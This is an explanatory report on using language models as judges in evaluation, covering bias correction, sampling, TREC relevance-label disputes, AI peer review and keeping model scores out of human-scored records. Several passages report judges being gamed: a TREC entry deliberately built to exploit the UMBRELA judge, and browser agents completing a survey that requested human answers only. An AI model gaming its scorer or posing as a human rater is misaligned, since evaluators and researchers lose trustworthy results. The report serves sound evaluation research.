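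The Rogan–Gladen estimator also assumes that the judge's error rates stay the same from one system to the next. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that this assumption can fail badly. It measures judge quality as sensitivity + specificity − 1, where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect. On biology questions, the judge Mistral Large scored 0.38 on answers from Qwen 2.5 but only 0.09 on answers from Gemma 3. Reusing one human-scored set for both models can make the worse model look better, with an interval that makes the wrong result look reliable. Fiedler recommends reporting judge quality separately for each model, with intervals, before relying on a shared correction. This requires human scores for every model, which removes much of the saving.

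Switching to a new judge takes less work than switching to a new chatbot. The evaluator can run the new judge on all 2,000 answers and compare its scores with the 200 human scores already collected. A new chatbot gives new answers, which the raters haven't seen.

### What the correction leaves unrepaired

Correcting the judge's average score doesn't correct its individual scores. In the sample, the raters failed 26 of the 162 answers that the judge passed, and passed 8 of the 38 that it failed. If the same rates hold across the full set, about 257 of the judge's 1,600 passes and 84 of its 400 fails are wrong, but the evaluator can identify only the errors in the sample.

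The correction may not hold for parts of the set either. The judge could be 9 points too generous overall but 25 points too generous on answers in Spanish. If a tenth of the answers are in Spanish, a random sample of 200 will contain only about 20 of them, and their average human score would have a standard error of around 10 points. An evaluator who wants a separate figure for Spanish needs a larger sample of Spanish answers.

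Errors in the human scores also carry over in full to the combined estimate. If the raters accept last year's deadline in 5% of the answers, the estimate will be 5 points too high, however many answers the judge scores. Lee and colleagues assume that raters agree or have a fixed procedure for settling disagreements, and Gao and colleagues leave disagreement between raters out of their model. When human scores are as disputed as those in HealthBench, the choice of raters and how their disagreements are settled matter at least as much as the formula.

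### Sending uncertain answers to people

Instead of drawing a random sample, an evaluator might give raters the answers for which the judge's confidence is lowest. If confidence is high for 1,600 of 2,000 answers and low for 400, for example, the raters would grade answers from the 400. This puts human effort where the judge probably makes the most mistakes, but it can bias the pass rate.

| Judge's confidence | Answers | Judge passes | Raters would pass |
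|---|---|---|---|
| Confident | 1,600 | 1,360 (85%) | 1,264 (79%) |
| Unsure | 400 | 240 (60%) | 176 (44%) |
| All | 2,000 | 1,600 (80%) | 1,440 (72%) |

If raters score all 400 unsure answers and the judge's scores stand for the rest, the pass rate is (1,360 + 176) ÷ 2,000, or about 77%. That is 5 points too high, even though the raters did twice as much work as in the earlier example, because the judge also passes too many of the answers it is confident about and nobody checked those. Applying the 16-point bias from the unsure answers to all 2,000 is no better, because it gives 64%, which is too low.

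*From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) describes a simple solution. Raters score a random sample from each confidence band, and the evaluator weights each band's pass rate by the band's share of all answers. Here the estimate averages 0.8 × 79% + 0.2 × 44% = 72%. This works even if the judge's stated confidence is inaccurate, and the confidence helps as long as pass rates differ between bands.

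Even then, having raters score more of the unsure answers may not make the pass rate more precise. If 200 human scores are divided in proportion to the bands, with 40 going to the unsure answers, the standard error from human scores alone is about 0.030, slightly better than the 0.032 from a plain random sample. Giving each band 100 scores raises it to 0.034, because half the scores then go to a fifth of the answers.

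More elaborate methods choose individual outputs for human scoring as results come in. *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores* (2026) found that these methods can look useful compared with a plain random sample, but not compared with a sample divided into bands by judge score, which uses the same information. In *Industrializing Prediction-Powered Inference*, too, dividing the outputs by application domain worked about as well as choosing them by the judge's confidence, or slightly better, and took no extra engineering.

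Routing makes more sense when the evaluator needs a good score for each item. Tests of search engines, for example, need every document labelled for its relevance to a query. In *LLM-Assisted Relevance Assessments*, Takehi, Voorhees and colleagues (2025) have a model estimate the probability that each document is relevant, and use these estimates to choose which documents people label. They then train a second model on the human labels to correct the estimates for the remaining documents and update the choice of what to label next. They report that this method beat existing ones at almost every labelling budget.

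The corrected labels for the remaining documents are still predictions, and the model's confident mistakes are the least likely to reach a person. The evaluator can look for these by also sending raters a small random sample of the confident cases. If some outputs are more likely than others to reach the raters, the software should record each output's probability of selection, and the evaluator should weight its human score by 1 divided by that probability when estimating the average. The weighted sample can't represent outputs that had no chance of selection. Many prediction-powered methods assume that the sampling plan is fixed in advance, as *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) points out, so an evaluator who uses early results to choose what raters see next needs a method designed for that.

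## Should model judgments be kept out of the record?

A corrected pass rate relies partly on a model judge's scores, so the evaluator has to decide whether that rate can enter the validated record. The evaluator can choose from three rules. Full exclusion admits only human scores. Reference exclusion lets model scores count towards a finding, but not serve as the reference for checking another scorer. Labelled admission allows any use of model scores, as long as each score is labelled with the model that gave it and how the evaluator ran that model.

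Much of the argument comes from research on search engines. The Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), which NIST sponsors, has compared search systems every year since 1991. Raters label how relevant each retrieved document is to the query. Researchers reuse these labels to score new systems, so an error in the record can affect many later findings.

### The answer key as a ceiling

Ian Soboroff of NIST argues in *Don't Use LLMs to Make Relevance Judgments* (2024) that scoring and searching are the same task, because a search system and a scorer labeling documents both predict which documents are relevant. An evaluation treats the scorer's predictions as true and measures the system's predictions against them. No system can therefore score higher than a copy of the answer key, and a system that is right where the key is wrong is marked as making an error.

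Suppose a model judge labels 100 documents, gets ten wrong, and its labels are used to score search systems. A system that makes the same ten mistakes scores 100%, while one that gets every document right scores 90%. Soboroff warns that being better could make a new model look worse than the old one that produced the labels.

Human answer keys set a ceiling too. Soboroff acknowledges this, and notes that a second rater would score less than perfectly against the first. He accepts the human ceiling because search systems are meant to extend what people can do, which makes human performance the ideal. This reasoning is harder to accept once models outperform the people who write the key. Geekweek's *AI sprawdziła badania medyczne. Ludzie przestali być potrzebni?* describes an experiment in which Claude Opus 5.5 found 96% of the errors that researchers had planted in papers on clinical trials.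 Human reviewers had found 27% in a 2008 study. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because nobody had asked those reviewers to list every error and many may have stopped at the first serious one. It also doesn't measure false alarms.

Planting errors also gets around the ceiling. The researchers had put the errors there themselves, so the answer key didn't depend on what a reviewer or a model could spot. RAND's harness gives evaluators the same advantage when it rewrites an answer to violate the rubric.

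Soboroff makes an exception for a judge that knows more than the systems it scores, for example because it has learned from human labels for the same queries. A rubric that states the deadline gives a judge this kind of advantage, even over a chatbot that knows far more about benefits. In *Perspectives on Large Language Models for Relevance Judgment*, Faggioli, Dietz and colleagues (2023) object that if people supply the extra facts, the evaluation still depends on people, and if software finds them, the tested system could probably find them too. This is a fair objection to removing people altogether, but not to using a judge with a rubric that people wrote. The ceiling matters more when a judge gives an overall score from its own knowledge.

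### Systems built with the judge

An evaluation becomes circular when developers build or train a system with the same judge that later scores it. *LLM-based Relevance Assessment Still Can't Replace Human Relevance Assessment* (Clarke and Dietz, 2024) reports a demonstration of this at TREC 2024. The organisers were testing UMBRELA, an open-source tool that has GPT-4o label passages from 0 (irrelevant) to 3 (perfectly relevant). Clarke's team entered a system that collected the top results of 15 preliminary searches, had GPT-4o judge them using a different prompt from UMBRELA's, and ranked them by those judgments. The system came 5th under UMBRELA's labels and 28th under the human raters' labels.

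That entry was a deliberate attempt to exploit the judge, but developers also have honest reasons to build a model judge into their systems. Another of the team's entries used one to reorder the results of a standard system, which moved it from 9th place to 4th under the raters' labels. This improved the search results but made the judge less useful as an independent test.

Clarke and Dietz then simulated what would happen if every system reordered its results with UMBRELA. They compared rankings with Kendall's tau, which is 1 if two rankings put every pair of systems in the same order and −1 if they put every pair in the opposite order:

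share of pairs in the opposite order = (1 − tau) ÷ 2

| Systems compared | Tau between UMBRELA and raters, as submitted | Tau after every system uses UMBRELA |
|---|---|---|
| Top 60 | 0.84 | 0.63 |
| Top 20 | 0.51 | 0.44 |
| Top 15 | 0.56 | 0.49 |

Among the top 60, the share of pairs in the opposite order rose from 8% to 18%. Twelve systems now scored above 0.95 out of 1 with UMBRELA's labels but only 0.68 to 0.72 with the raters'. This is a worst case, because the systems sorted their results by the same labels used to score them, which almost guarantees a high score. Among the top 20, tau fell only slightly, so most of the disagreement there has some other cause.

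In *LLM-Evaluation Tropes*, Dietz, Zendel and colleagues (2025) suggest reserving one model for scoring, hiding its identity and prompt from developers, or rotating several judges. None of these precautions gives complete protection, because different models learn from much of the same text. An evaluator testing a commercial chatbot also usually can't find out which judges its developer used. The better check, as for any system that developers have optimised for a judge's score, is to have human raters score some of the finished chatbot's answers. If those answers are a random sample, the correction described earlier can then remove the inflation from the pass rate.

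### Old scores as references for new judges

If the record mixes human and model scores, a later evaluator may use both to check a new judge. Suppose the record contains an old judge's scores for 100 answers, and 15 of those scores are wrong. A new judge that makes five mistakes, all on other answers, agrees with the record on 80. A worse judge that makes 15 mistakes, ten of them the same as the old judge's, agrees on 90. An evaluator who picks the judge with the higher agreement will pick the worse one.

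Human reference scores also contain mistakes that a new judge may share. But an old judge's scores are probably a less independent check on the new judge than human scores are, because model judges in the Indian-language study agreed much more closely with one another than with people on subjective criteria.

Dietz and colleagues describe a longer loop, in which a judge's labels train search systems and the systems' outputs then train the next judge. Small errors could grow with each round. The researchers recommend checking every generation against the same set of human scores and watching for a fall in agreement.

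Human scores can lose their value as references too, so a reference set without model scores still needs renewing. Once an evaluator publishes human scores, they may end up in the training data of a new model, which could then match them from memory. Dietz and colleagues therefore want a trusted organisation to keep some test items hidden, and evaluators to collect fresh human scores regularly.

### Closed models that change

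Faggioli and colleagues point out that a company can change its model at any time without telling the people who use it as a judge. It can also withdraw the model. Publishing the scoring software doesn't solve this. UMBRELA is open source, but it sends its requests to GPT-4o, which only OpenAI can preserve. If a reader reruns the scoring and gets a different result, it may be impossible to tell whether the original score was a mistake or the model has changed.

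An evaluator can't rerun a human panel either. Raters leave, and Faggioli and colleagues note that the same person's view of what is relevant changes over time. Even with a closed model, the evaluator can keep the output, the prompt, the settings and the verdict, so a reader can check the score without rerunning the model.

An unannounced update to a judge model can do more damage than losing a human rater, because it can shift every later score in the same direction. If an evaluator uses the judge to score one chatbot in March and another in June, the difference between their scores might come from a change in the judge. Having the judge rescore some of the March answers in June would help detect this.

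### Responsibility and human needs

The Times Higher Education opinion article *AI is not a peer, so it can't do peer review* argues that authors can question human reviewers and persuade them, whereas a model has no stake in whether a finding is true. The same applies to scores. If a developer disputes a fail, the evaluator can ask a human rater, for example, whether they noticed the deadline in sentence 4. A model judge will also produce an explanation, but it is a new output that may not reveal what led to the original score.

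Readers of a record rarely question individual raters, who may be anonymous contractors, and instead hold the evaluator responsible. A named person can also take responsibility for a model's score, but only if they actually check the quoted passage against the rubric. Dietz and colleagues cite experiments in which people who saw a model's answer first tended to go along with it, even when it was plainly wrong. They suggest planting some wrong labels to see whether reviewers catch them.

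Clarke and Dietz make the more basic objection that only people can say what is useful, because search engines exist to serve people. This would rule out even a very accurate model judge. The objection is convincing for a criterion such as "a citizen could follow these instructions", but much less so for "states the application deadline", which doesn't depend on anyone's needs once the rubric gives the date. Hired raters are also only stand-ins for users. Soboroff describes TREC's raters as deciding whether they would include a document in a report that they never write.

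### The TREC dispute

The main evidence against exclusion also comes from TREC 2024. Upadhyay, Pradeep and colleagues (2024), in *A Large-Scale Study of Relevance Assessments with Large Language Models*, examined 77 sets of search results from 19 teams and compared four ways of labelling the passages:

- raters worked alone;
- raters labelled only the passages that UMBRELA hadn't marked as irrelevant;
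- raters saw UMBRELA's labels for those passages and corrected them;
- UMBRELA worked alone.

UMBRELA labelled passages for all 301 queries, while raters working alone covered 27. On those 27, the ranking of systems from UMBRELA's labels had a tau of 0.89 with the ranking from the raters' labels when systems were scored on the quality of their top 20 results. The two rankings disagreed on the order of only about 5% of pairs of systems. On two other measures, tau was 0.93 and 0.94. Faggioli and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which rankings from two sets of human labels had a tau of 0.90. That experiment used a different measure and different documents, but its result suggests that UMBRELA ranked the systems about as well as a second group of raters would have.

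Upadhyay and colleagues also concluded that human help brought no obvious benefit, since the two mixed methods didn't seem to match the human-only ranking any better than UMBRELA did. This evidence is weaker than it appears because they compared UMBRELA with the raters on the same queries, but each mixed method used different queries from the human-only method. A system that does well on one set of queries may do worse on another, which would make the mixed methods look less accurate than they are, so the study could have missed a benefit from human help.

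UMBRELA was much less reliable on individual queries, where the average tau between its rankings and the raters' was only 0.55. It was also more lenient, labelling 108 of 332 passages irrelevant for an average query, while raters labelled 172 irrelevant. But the raters weren't always right. For the query "why are cancer rates higher on the east coast", a rater gave the top label to a passage about people of Eastern European Jewish heritage. UMBRELA labelled it irrelevant, and Upadhyay and colleagues agreed.

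Faggioli and colleagues found a similar pattern with GPT-3.5 in 2023. Its yes/no labels agreed with the human raters' labels at a kappa of 0.26, half of what an earlier study had found between people, but the same search system ranked first under both sets of labels.

Clarke and Dietz reply that a high tau across all the systems is misleading, because the worst ones are easy to tell apart from the rest. Among the top 20, tau was 0.51, which means UMBRELA and the raters ordered about a quarter of the pairs differently. UMBRELA ranked the raters' top system sixth, and the system it ranked first was fifth in the raters' ranking. These mistakes matter because researchers usually have to show that a new system beats the best existing ones.

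But the top systems are close in quality, and 27 queries may be too few to rank them reliably. Two groups of raters might have disagreed about them nearly as often. Upadhyay and colleagues couldn't check this because they didn't have the time or money for a second set of human labels. Clarke and Dietz acknowledge that chance may explain some of the differences. The study supports using UMBRELA to separate good systems from poor ones, but not to identify the best one.

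Soboroff co-authored the study by Upadhyay and colleagues, even though he had argued against model-made keys. The two positions can be reconciled because the study shows that UMBRELA could rank most of the systems of 2024, while Soboroff is concerned about later systems that might be better than the judge. Dietz and colleagues raise the same concern about any judge validated only on existing systems.

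### Editors who preferred AI reviews

In 2026, Gary King and Steven Worthington of Harvard University compared human and AI reviews of academic papers. According to Times Higher Education, they took 134 human reviews of 124 papers from rapidPeer, a service that pays academics to review drafts, and had Claude Opus write a matching review for each. GPT-5.5 preferred the AI review in every pair. Three former journal editors looked at ten randomly chosen pairs and preferred the AI review 87% of the time. King said he and Worthington had expected to find a good justification for human reviewing.

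If every editor judged all ten pairs, 87% means 26 of 30 verdicts. Those verdicts aren't independent, because the editors read the same reviews. Treating them as ten observations gives a 95% interval of about 56% to 97%. The size of the preference is therefore very uncertain, but the preference probably isn't due to chance.

The study's design is a bigger problem because the editors and GPT-5.5 saw the reviews but not the papers, as the political scientist Musgrave points out in *The Machine Starts*. They could tell which review was clearer or more thorough, but not whether its criticisms were correct. Musgrave also notes that King and Worthington didn't test whether the style of the AI reviews explained their appeal. GPT-5.5 preferred the AI review every time, but at least some of the editors' verdicts went the other way, so a record containing only the model's verdicts would have overstated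 the result.

Other research does check the criticisms against the papers. For *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists spent 469 hours scoring 2,960 individual criticisms from human and AI reviews of 82 papers in Nature-family journals. The AI reviewers made more incorrect criticisms than the top-rated human reviewer, but their correct ones were more often significant and well supported. About a quarter of the AI criticisms had no close match in the human reviews. The AI reviewers' criticisms also overlapped far more than the human reviewers' did (21.0% against 3.1%), so a panel of AI reviewers would offer less variety than its size suggests. The researchers concluded that AI should complement human reviewers rather than replace them.

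*AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) reports on AAAI-26, a major AI conference that gave participants AI reviews alongside human ones. In a survey that received 5,834 responses, participants preferred the AI reviews on several criteria, including technical accuracy. The survey was optional, so people with strong views may be overrepresented.

These studies all concern writing reviews, which isn't quite the same as scoring against a rubric. A reviewer who finds three serious faults and misses a fourth can still be useful, but a scorer has to give the right verdict on every criterion. The studies do weaken the claim that human judgment is always the better standard. King still has reservations, and asks whether OpenAI and Anthropic should decide what counts as good science. He and Worthington suggest that some journals could stop routinely using human reviews and have an editor decide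 from the paper, an AI review and the author's response.

### Sharing the work

Faggioli and colleagues describe four ways to divide the work between people and models. The examples here apply them to the benefits chatbot.

| Level | Example |
|---|---|
| Human judgment | A rater reads the answer and scores it without a model's help |
| AI assistance | A model lists every date in the answer, and a rater decides whether one is the deadline |
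| Human verification | A model suggests a pass or fail with a reason, and a rater accepts or rejects it |
| Fully automated | A model gives the final score |

In 2023, most of the paper's eleven authors did not think full automation was the best path to credible research. They considered AI assistance the most promising level of automation, but also the least explored. As a compromise, they proposed having people and a model label the same items, then comparing the labels and the resulting system rankings before deciding whether to share the model's labels. Anyone who releases a dataset should declare how they made the labels and publish the prompts and settings.

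Human verification is a less safe middle option than it looks, because the rater sees the model's suggestion first and may simply accept it. Soboroff prefers the opposite order, with a model checking for possible mistakes after the rater has finished. He cautions that just asking raters whether they meant to give a different label could also make them defer to the software. Either way, the record should show whether the rater saw a model's score before giving their own, because a score that a person merely approved is weaker evidence than an independent one.

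*LLM-Evaluation Tropes* brings together people from several sides of the dispute, including Clarke, Dietz and Nick Craswell, a co-author of the UMBRELA study. They agree that researchers can use model judgments in publications under three conditions:

- researchers have recently checked the judge against real users' judgments and also report other measures;
- the judge hasn't influenced the development of the systems it scores, and the researchers can show this;
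- the researchers have measured the judge's known biases and dealt with them.

They propose an annual competition to keep such checks current. Some teams would submit search systems, others would submit judges, and others would alter documents to try to fool both. Raters would provide new labels each year, and a better judge would replace the previous winner. Researchers could use the winner in their own experiments until the next round. This would be expensive, but many evaluators could share one set of human labels instead of each paying for their own.

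Dietz and colleagues also describe a case where excluding model judgments entirely would be impractical. Valence, which provides AI coaching for employees, uses a model judge partly so that human reviewers don't have to read sensitive conversations. It uses separate models to write and score the coaching, and calibrates the scores against a set labelled by people. A benefits office could face the same problem, since people tell its chatbot about their income and family. Raters could score conversations from volunteers instead, though these might differ from ordinary ones.

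### Which arguments support which rule

| Argument | What it supports |
|---|---|
| The answer key is a ceiling | Reference exclusion, especially when the judge relies on its own knowledge |
| Developers may have built the system with the judge | Full exclusion of the judge's scores for that system, unless a random human sample corrects the average |
| Later evaluators may check new judges against old ones | Reference exclusion |
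| Closed models change or disappear | Labelled admission, with the model version, date, prompt and settings |
| Nobody can question the judge | Full exclusion where people can contest individual scores, and otherwise a named person who is responsible |
| Only people can say what is useful | Full exclusion for criteria about people's needs or preferences |

Full exclusion makes sense in some cases, but these arguments don't justify it for every criterion and system. Labels alone aren't enough, because a later evaluator may download the scores and ignore the labels. The best general rule is probably to label model judgments, exclude them from the reference data, and store human and model scores in separate fields so that nobody mixes them by accident.

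For the 2,000 chatbot answers, the raters' 200 final scores would be the reference scores. The record could include the corrected pass rate of 71.4% as an estimate based on both the raters' and the judge's scores. It could also include the judge's verdicts on the other 1,800 answers, labeled as model judgments, but nobody should cite one as proof that a particular answer is good or bad.

Leaving out all of the judge's scores would lose very little information in this example, because they barely narrow the interval. The loss would be greater with a better judge, or when the evaluator is looking for rare failures. Even then, raters could independently score the answers that the judge flags, and the failures they confirm could enter the record as human scores. The number of confirmed failures would be a minimum, since it leaves out any failure that the judge didn't flag.

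## Building a human-scored record

A record of only human scores needs a procedure that keeps model judgments out, because they can get in without anyone deciding to include them. A rater may see a model's suggested score or quietly ask a chatbot for one, and sometimes the label on a score is wrong. *K-Dense BYOK* (Brueckner, Patel and colleagues, 2026) presents an AI research assistant and labels the benchmark results in its opening figure "scored by the authors". Its methods section discloses that a single AI judge, Grok 4.5, gave the scores, but anyone who looked only at the figure would take them for human scores.

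### From frozen outputs to a correction log

The evaluator first saves each output the raters will score, exactly as the chatbot produced it, with the question, the date and the chatbot's version, and computes a hash of the file so that anyone can detect a later change. Brueckner and colleagues submitted each of their 20 prompts once to each platform, without retries, and kept the output folder as the platform left it, so they couldn't pick the best of several attempts. But they didn't record which version of their own software they had tested, which makes the test harder to repeat.

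The rubric needs a version number and a hash too. The evaluator should finish revising it on practice outputs, because changing a criterion after seeing the real outputs can favour one system, even by accident. If raters still find a gap, the evaluator issues a new version and has them rescore every output the change affects.

Raters shouldn't know which system wrote an answer, but hiding the system's name may not be enough. Brueckner and colleagues' judge could work out the platform from the files, and some of the GDPval experts could probably recognise a model by its style. The evaluator can put every answer in the same plain layout and, after scoring, ask raters to guess which system wrote each one. If two systems appear equally often and about half of the guesses are right, the blinding probably worked.

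At least two raters then score each output without seeing each other's scores or a model's. For each criterion, the rater highlights the evidence before entering a score. If something is missing from the output, the rater instead describes how they searched for it, then enters the score. The software locks each score when the rater submits it.

The evaluator calculates agreement from these locked scores, before the raters discuss anything. *A Penny for Your Prompts* (Xu and Malkin, 2026), a study of chatbot use in online surveys, reports agreement before and after discussion for two researchers who sorted a set of answers by theme. Their agreement coefficient was 0.65 when they worked separately. They then resolved their conflicts, which necessarily brought agreement to 100%.

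A third person adjudicates the disagreements. The adjudicator sees the output, the rubric and both raters' evidence, but not their names, and records the reason for each decision. Some cases should stay unresolved. Tallam argues in the Hindustan Times that a credible human standard should also show where the evidence did not support a conclusion. If 144 of 200 answers pass, 50 fail and 6 remain unresolved, the evaluator can report a pass rate between 72% and 75%.

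The record keeps the raters' original scores alongside the final score. Without the originals, nobody could recalculate agreement, check whether one rater was unusually harsh, or try another way of settling disagreements.

Later corrections go into a log that people can add to but not edit. Each line gives the date, the old and new scores, the reason and the person responsible. Brueckner and colleagues gave their AI assistant no tool for writing to the log of its own actions, and raters likewise shouldn't be able to alter the log of theirs. If each line also includes the hash of the line before it, changing an old line creates a mismatch with the hash in the next one. This exposes later tampering, but it can't stop someone from entering a careless or false score.

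A correction can affect more than the entry it fixes. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) reports that grading errors in τ-bench, a test of customer service agents, made some agents look overconfident. An agent could be confident in a correct solution and still be marked wrong because of an error in the answer key. Removing the tasks with known errors improved almost every agent's score for predicting its own failures. After a correction, the evaluator should therefore recalculate every result that used the old score and give the record a new version number.

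### One complete entry

Take the four-sentence benefits answer from earlier, in which sentence 3 reads "Last year, applications closed on 30 June" and no sentence gives this year's deadline, 31 July. The entry for the deadline criterion might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Output | Answer 0147, from 12 May 2026, with the question, full text and hash |
| Selection | Random sample of 200 from 2,000 answers |
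| System | Code K (raters did not know the name) |
| Rubric | Version 1.2, with hash |
| Criterion | "States this year's application deadline, 31 July 2026. Last year's date does not count." |
| Rater A, benefits caseworker | Pass, 20 May, 10:14. Sentence 3: "applications closed on 30 June" |
| Rater B, former applicant | Fail, 20 May, 15:40. Read sentences 1 to 4 for a 2026 deadline. Closest passage: sentence 3, which gives last year's |
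| Agreement before discussion | No |
| Adjudicator, senior caseworker | Fail, 22 May. Rater A overlooked "Last year". The rubric is clear and needs no change |
| Final score | Fail |
| Model involvement | Nobody saw a model's score. Both raters and the adjudicator declared that they used no AI |
| Corrections | 5 June: the benefits office moved the deadline to 31 August. Score unchanged, because the answer gives no deadline for this year |

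The correction would have been more complicated if the chatbot had answered "31 July", which was right on 12 May and wrong by 5 June. The fairest rule is to score an answer against the facts on the day the chatbot gave it. The evaluator can test separately whether the chatbot now gives the current answer.

Some information belongs to the record as a whole, such as the agreement on each criterion and the number of unresolved cases. Tallam suggests buyers also ask when the evaluator last refreshed the reference set against live traffic. She recommends that they look at routine requests and difficult edge cases separately, because a single pass rate for an unexplained mixture doesn't show how the chatbot performs from day to day.

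### When raters see a model's suggestions

Some evaluators try to save time by having a model fill in the scores and a person check them. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) tested this with 410 crowd workers, who labelled themes in excerpts from community conversations. The main set was 200 excerpts from New York discussions about COVID-19 and vaccination, with labels such as "not wanting to get the virus". Five people read each excerpt, and a label counted if at least three chose it.

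One group worked without help. The others saw GPT-4's suggested labels either as plain text, as text that named AI as the source, or already highlighted on the form.

| New York excerpts | No suggestions | GPT-4's suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| Average time per excerpt | 54 seconds | 66–79 seconds |
| GPT-4's labels that at least three of five people chose | 40% | 81–87% |
| GPT-4's labels that all five people chose | 8% | 28–38% |
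| GPT-4's average F1 against the human labels | 0.47 | 0.79 (plain text) |

The suggestions didn't make people faster, although some of the extra time went on answering a question about how helpful the suggestions were. People who saw suggestions reported more confidence in their answers and a better understanding of the task, but they did not do significantly better on test questions, which people failed about 12% of the time overall. Telling people that the suggestions came from AI didn't stop them from adopting most of them.

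GPT-4's labels were the same throughout, so all of the rise in its F1 came from changes in the human labels. The suggestions may have improved some of those labels, because the workers' unaided agreement was only low to medium and they could have missed themes that GPT-4 labelled. Schroeder and colleagues had no expert labels to check this against. Even if the human labels improved, the F1 of 0.79 isn't an independent measure of GPT-4's accuracy, since GPT-4 helped to produce the labels it was tested against.

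The suggestions also changed what a researcher would conclude about the community. People found "basing decisions on data" as a reason for vaccination in 4 of the 200 excerpts without suggestions and in 19 with GPT-4's plain-text suggestions.

Leaving the model that suggested labels out of later tests may not be enough. Labels from GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 70B had an average F1 of 0.62 with each other, compared with 0.47 and 0.44 against the unaided human labels. Human labels that have shifted towards GPT-4's would therefore probably inflate Llama's scores too.

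Showing raters the model's score can also inflate their agreement with each other. Suppose each rater would independently match a model's pass or fail 70% of the time. If their disagreements with the model are independent, two raters agree with each other on 0.7² + 0.3² = 58% of answers. Now suppose both see the model's score, and each adopts it in half of the cases where they would have disagreed. Each then matches the model 85% of the time, and the two raters agree on 0.85² + 0.15² = 74.5% of answers. The raters look more reliable and the model looks more accurate, although neither has improved.

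Experts might resist suggestions better than these crowd workers did, but Schroeder and colleagues didn't test this. The safe choice for a human-scored record is a form with no scores filled in.

### Raters who secretly use chatbots

A blank form doesn't help if the rater pastes the answer into a chatbot. The newest figures come from Xu and Malkin, who surveyed 250 people about drones and privacy in July and August 2025. In the basic version of the survey, they suspected 8% of participants on Prolific of using a chatbot, compared with 83.7% on Amazon Mechanical Turk. Researchers use both platforms to hire people for online tasks.

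Xu and Malkin based these figures on copying and pasting and on people's own admissions, so some of the suspicions may be wrong. Still, the gap is large enough that the choice of platform matters. They also found that 41% of the Mechanical Turk participants had closely related IP addresses, while none on Prolific did. If one person runs several accounts, two apparently independent scores could come from the same rater.

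Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026) surveyed 155 researchers about crowd workers' use of language models for *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* Of the 100 who had collected free-text answers from crowd workers, 44 had noticed responses that seemed to come from a language model. That figure doesn't measure how common such responses are. Six of the 44 kept the responses in their data without any special treatment, so suspected model-written text was counted as human. Nine of the 155 admitted using AI to answer parts of the survey itself.

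All these figures concern written answers, and the rate for rubric scoring could be quite different. Choosing pass or fail takes less effort than writing a paragraph, so a rater has less to gain from a chatbot, but reading a long report against 20 criteria is tedious enough to tempt people. Cheating would also be harder to detect, because a pass and a highlighted sentence contain almost no text, and methods for detecting model-written text usually need a lot of it, as *Evaluating LLM-Contaminated Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (2025) points out.

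Asking raters not to use AI takes little effort and probably helps. On Prolific, Xu and Malkin suspected 4 of 50 people of using AI without such a request and none of 50 with one, a difference that could be due to chance. *Prevalence and Prevention of Large Language Model Use in Crowd Work*, an earlier study in which 720 Prolific workers summarised scientific abstracts, provides stronger evidence. Estimated use fell from 27.6% to 15.9% when the researchers explicitly asked workers not to use a language model and showed them the abstract as an image, which is harder to copy. Asking people to summarise "in your own words" had little effect, so the request should be explicit.

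Asking people afterwards whether they used a chatbot identifies only some of those who did. In the abstract study, 11 of the 31 workers with the clearest signs of chatbot use admitted it. In Xu and Malkin's survey, every Prolific participant denied it, including those the researchers suspected.

Copying and pasting was the most useful sign in that survey. It should work even better in a scoring tool where raters highlight evidence on the screen, since they have little reason to copy an answer out. It won't catch someone who takes a screenshot or types the question into a phone. Blocking copying is less attractive because it removes that sign. When Xu and Malkin blocked it on Mechanical Turk, they still suspected at least 27.5% of participants, and 29.4% gave useless answers such as "yes" to an open question.

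Speed is a poor guide to whether a model wrote a response. Of the 44 researchers who had noticed model-written responses, 28 counted unusually fast work as a sign. But the people Xu and Malkin suspected of using a model took a median of 607 seconds, against 372 for the others, although that difference could be due to chance.

AI agents that operate a web browser could soon do a rater's whole task. In February 2026, Xu and Malkin told three such agents to complete their survey. When the survey included a request for human answers only, the Claude and Gemini agents each refused in all 30 attempts, while Perplexity's agent finished 7 of 30. The agents that finished a survey nearly always admitted to being AI when asked. An evaluator shouldn't rely on this, because a user could instruct an agent to lie and the products change quickly.

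The best protection for a record that others will cite is probably a small group of raters whom the evaluator knows and pays properly, working in a locked-down browser like those used for exams. If the evaluator still suspects a rater, another rater can rescore the same outputs, and the evaluator can note the replacement and the reason in the log. The evaluator shouldn't decide whether to replace a score based on whether it matches a model judge's, because throwing out the matching scores would make the record overstate how much people disagree with the judge.

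### What a judge can do outside the record

A model judge can still help build the record as long as it never supplies a score, though each use has its own risk.

**Testing a draft rubric.** Before any rater starts, the evaluator can quickly check for vague wording by running several model judges on practice outputs and looking for criteria they interpret differently. But the evaluator may keep rewriting the rubric until the judges agree, and end up with criteria that are easy for a machine to score instead of the ones that matter. *Best Practice*, July 2026 guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, warns of the same pressure whenever evaluators automate grading. For example, judges would agree more on "contains a date" than on "tells the citizen when to apply", but an output that gave last year's deadline would meet the first criterion.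 Judges can also agree on points the rubric doesn't cover, as they did on the Thai bar exam, so a few people should try the draft too.

A judge can put likely failures at the front of the queue so that raters find serious problems early. But if the money runs out before raters finish the queue, the recorded pass rate will be too low. In the earlier example, the judge failed 400 of 2,000 answers, and raters passed only 8 of the 38 judge-failed answers in their sample. If raters start with the judge's fails and stop after 200 answers, the recorded pass rate will be about 21% for a chatbot whose true rate is near 72%. The evaluator should draw the random sample first, use the judge only to order the answers within it, and have raters finish it. Raters who know that the worst answers come first may expect failures, so it is better not to tell them how the queue is ordered.

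Once the human scores are locked, the evaluator can compare them with a model judge's scores and send the disagreements to another rater. Rechecking only the disagreements will find some mistakes, but it will miss every mistake that the first rater and the judge share.

Suppose the final human scores are wrong on 20 of 200 answers and the judge is wrong on 30, including 8 of those 20. The two disagree on 34 answers, 12 where only the human score is wrong and 22 where only the judge's score is wrong. The table shows what happens when a second rater checks those 34. In the last column, the second rater can see the judge's score and accepts it half the time when it is wrong.

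| | Before the recheck | Second rater always right | Second rater gives in half the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong human scores | 20 | 8 | 19 |
| Agreement with the judge | 83% | 89% | 94.5% |

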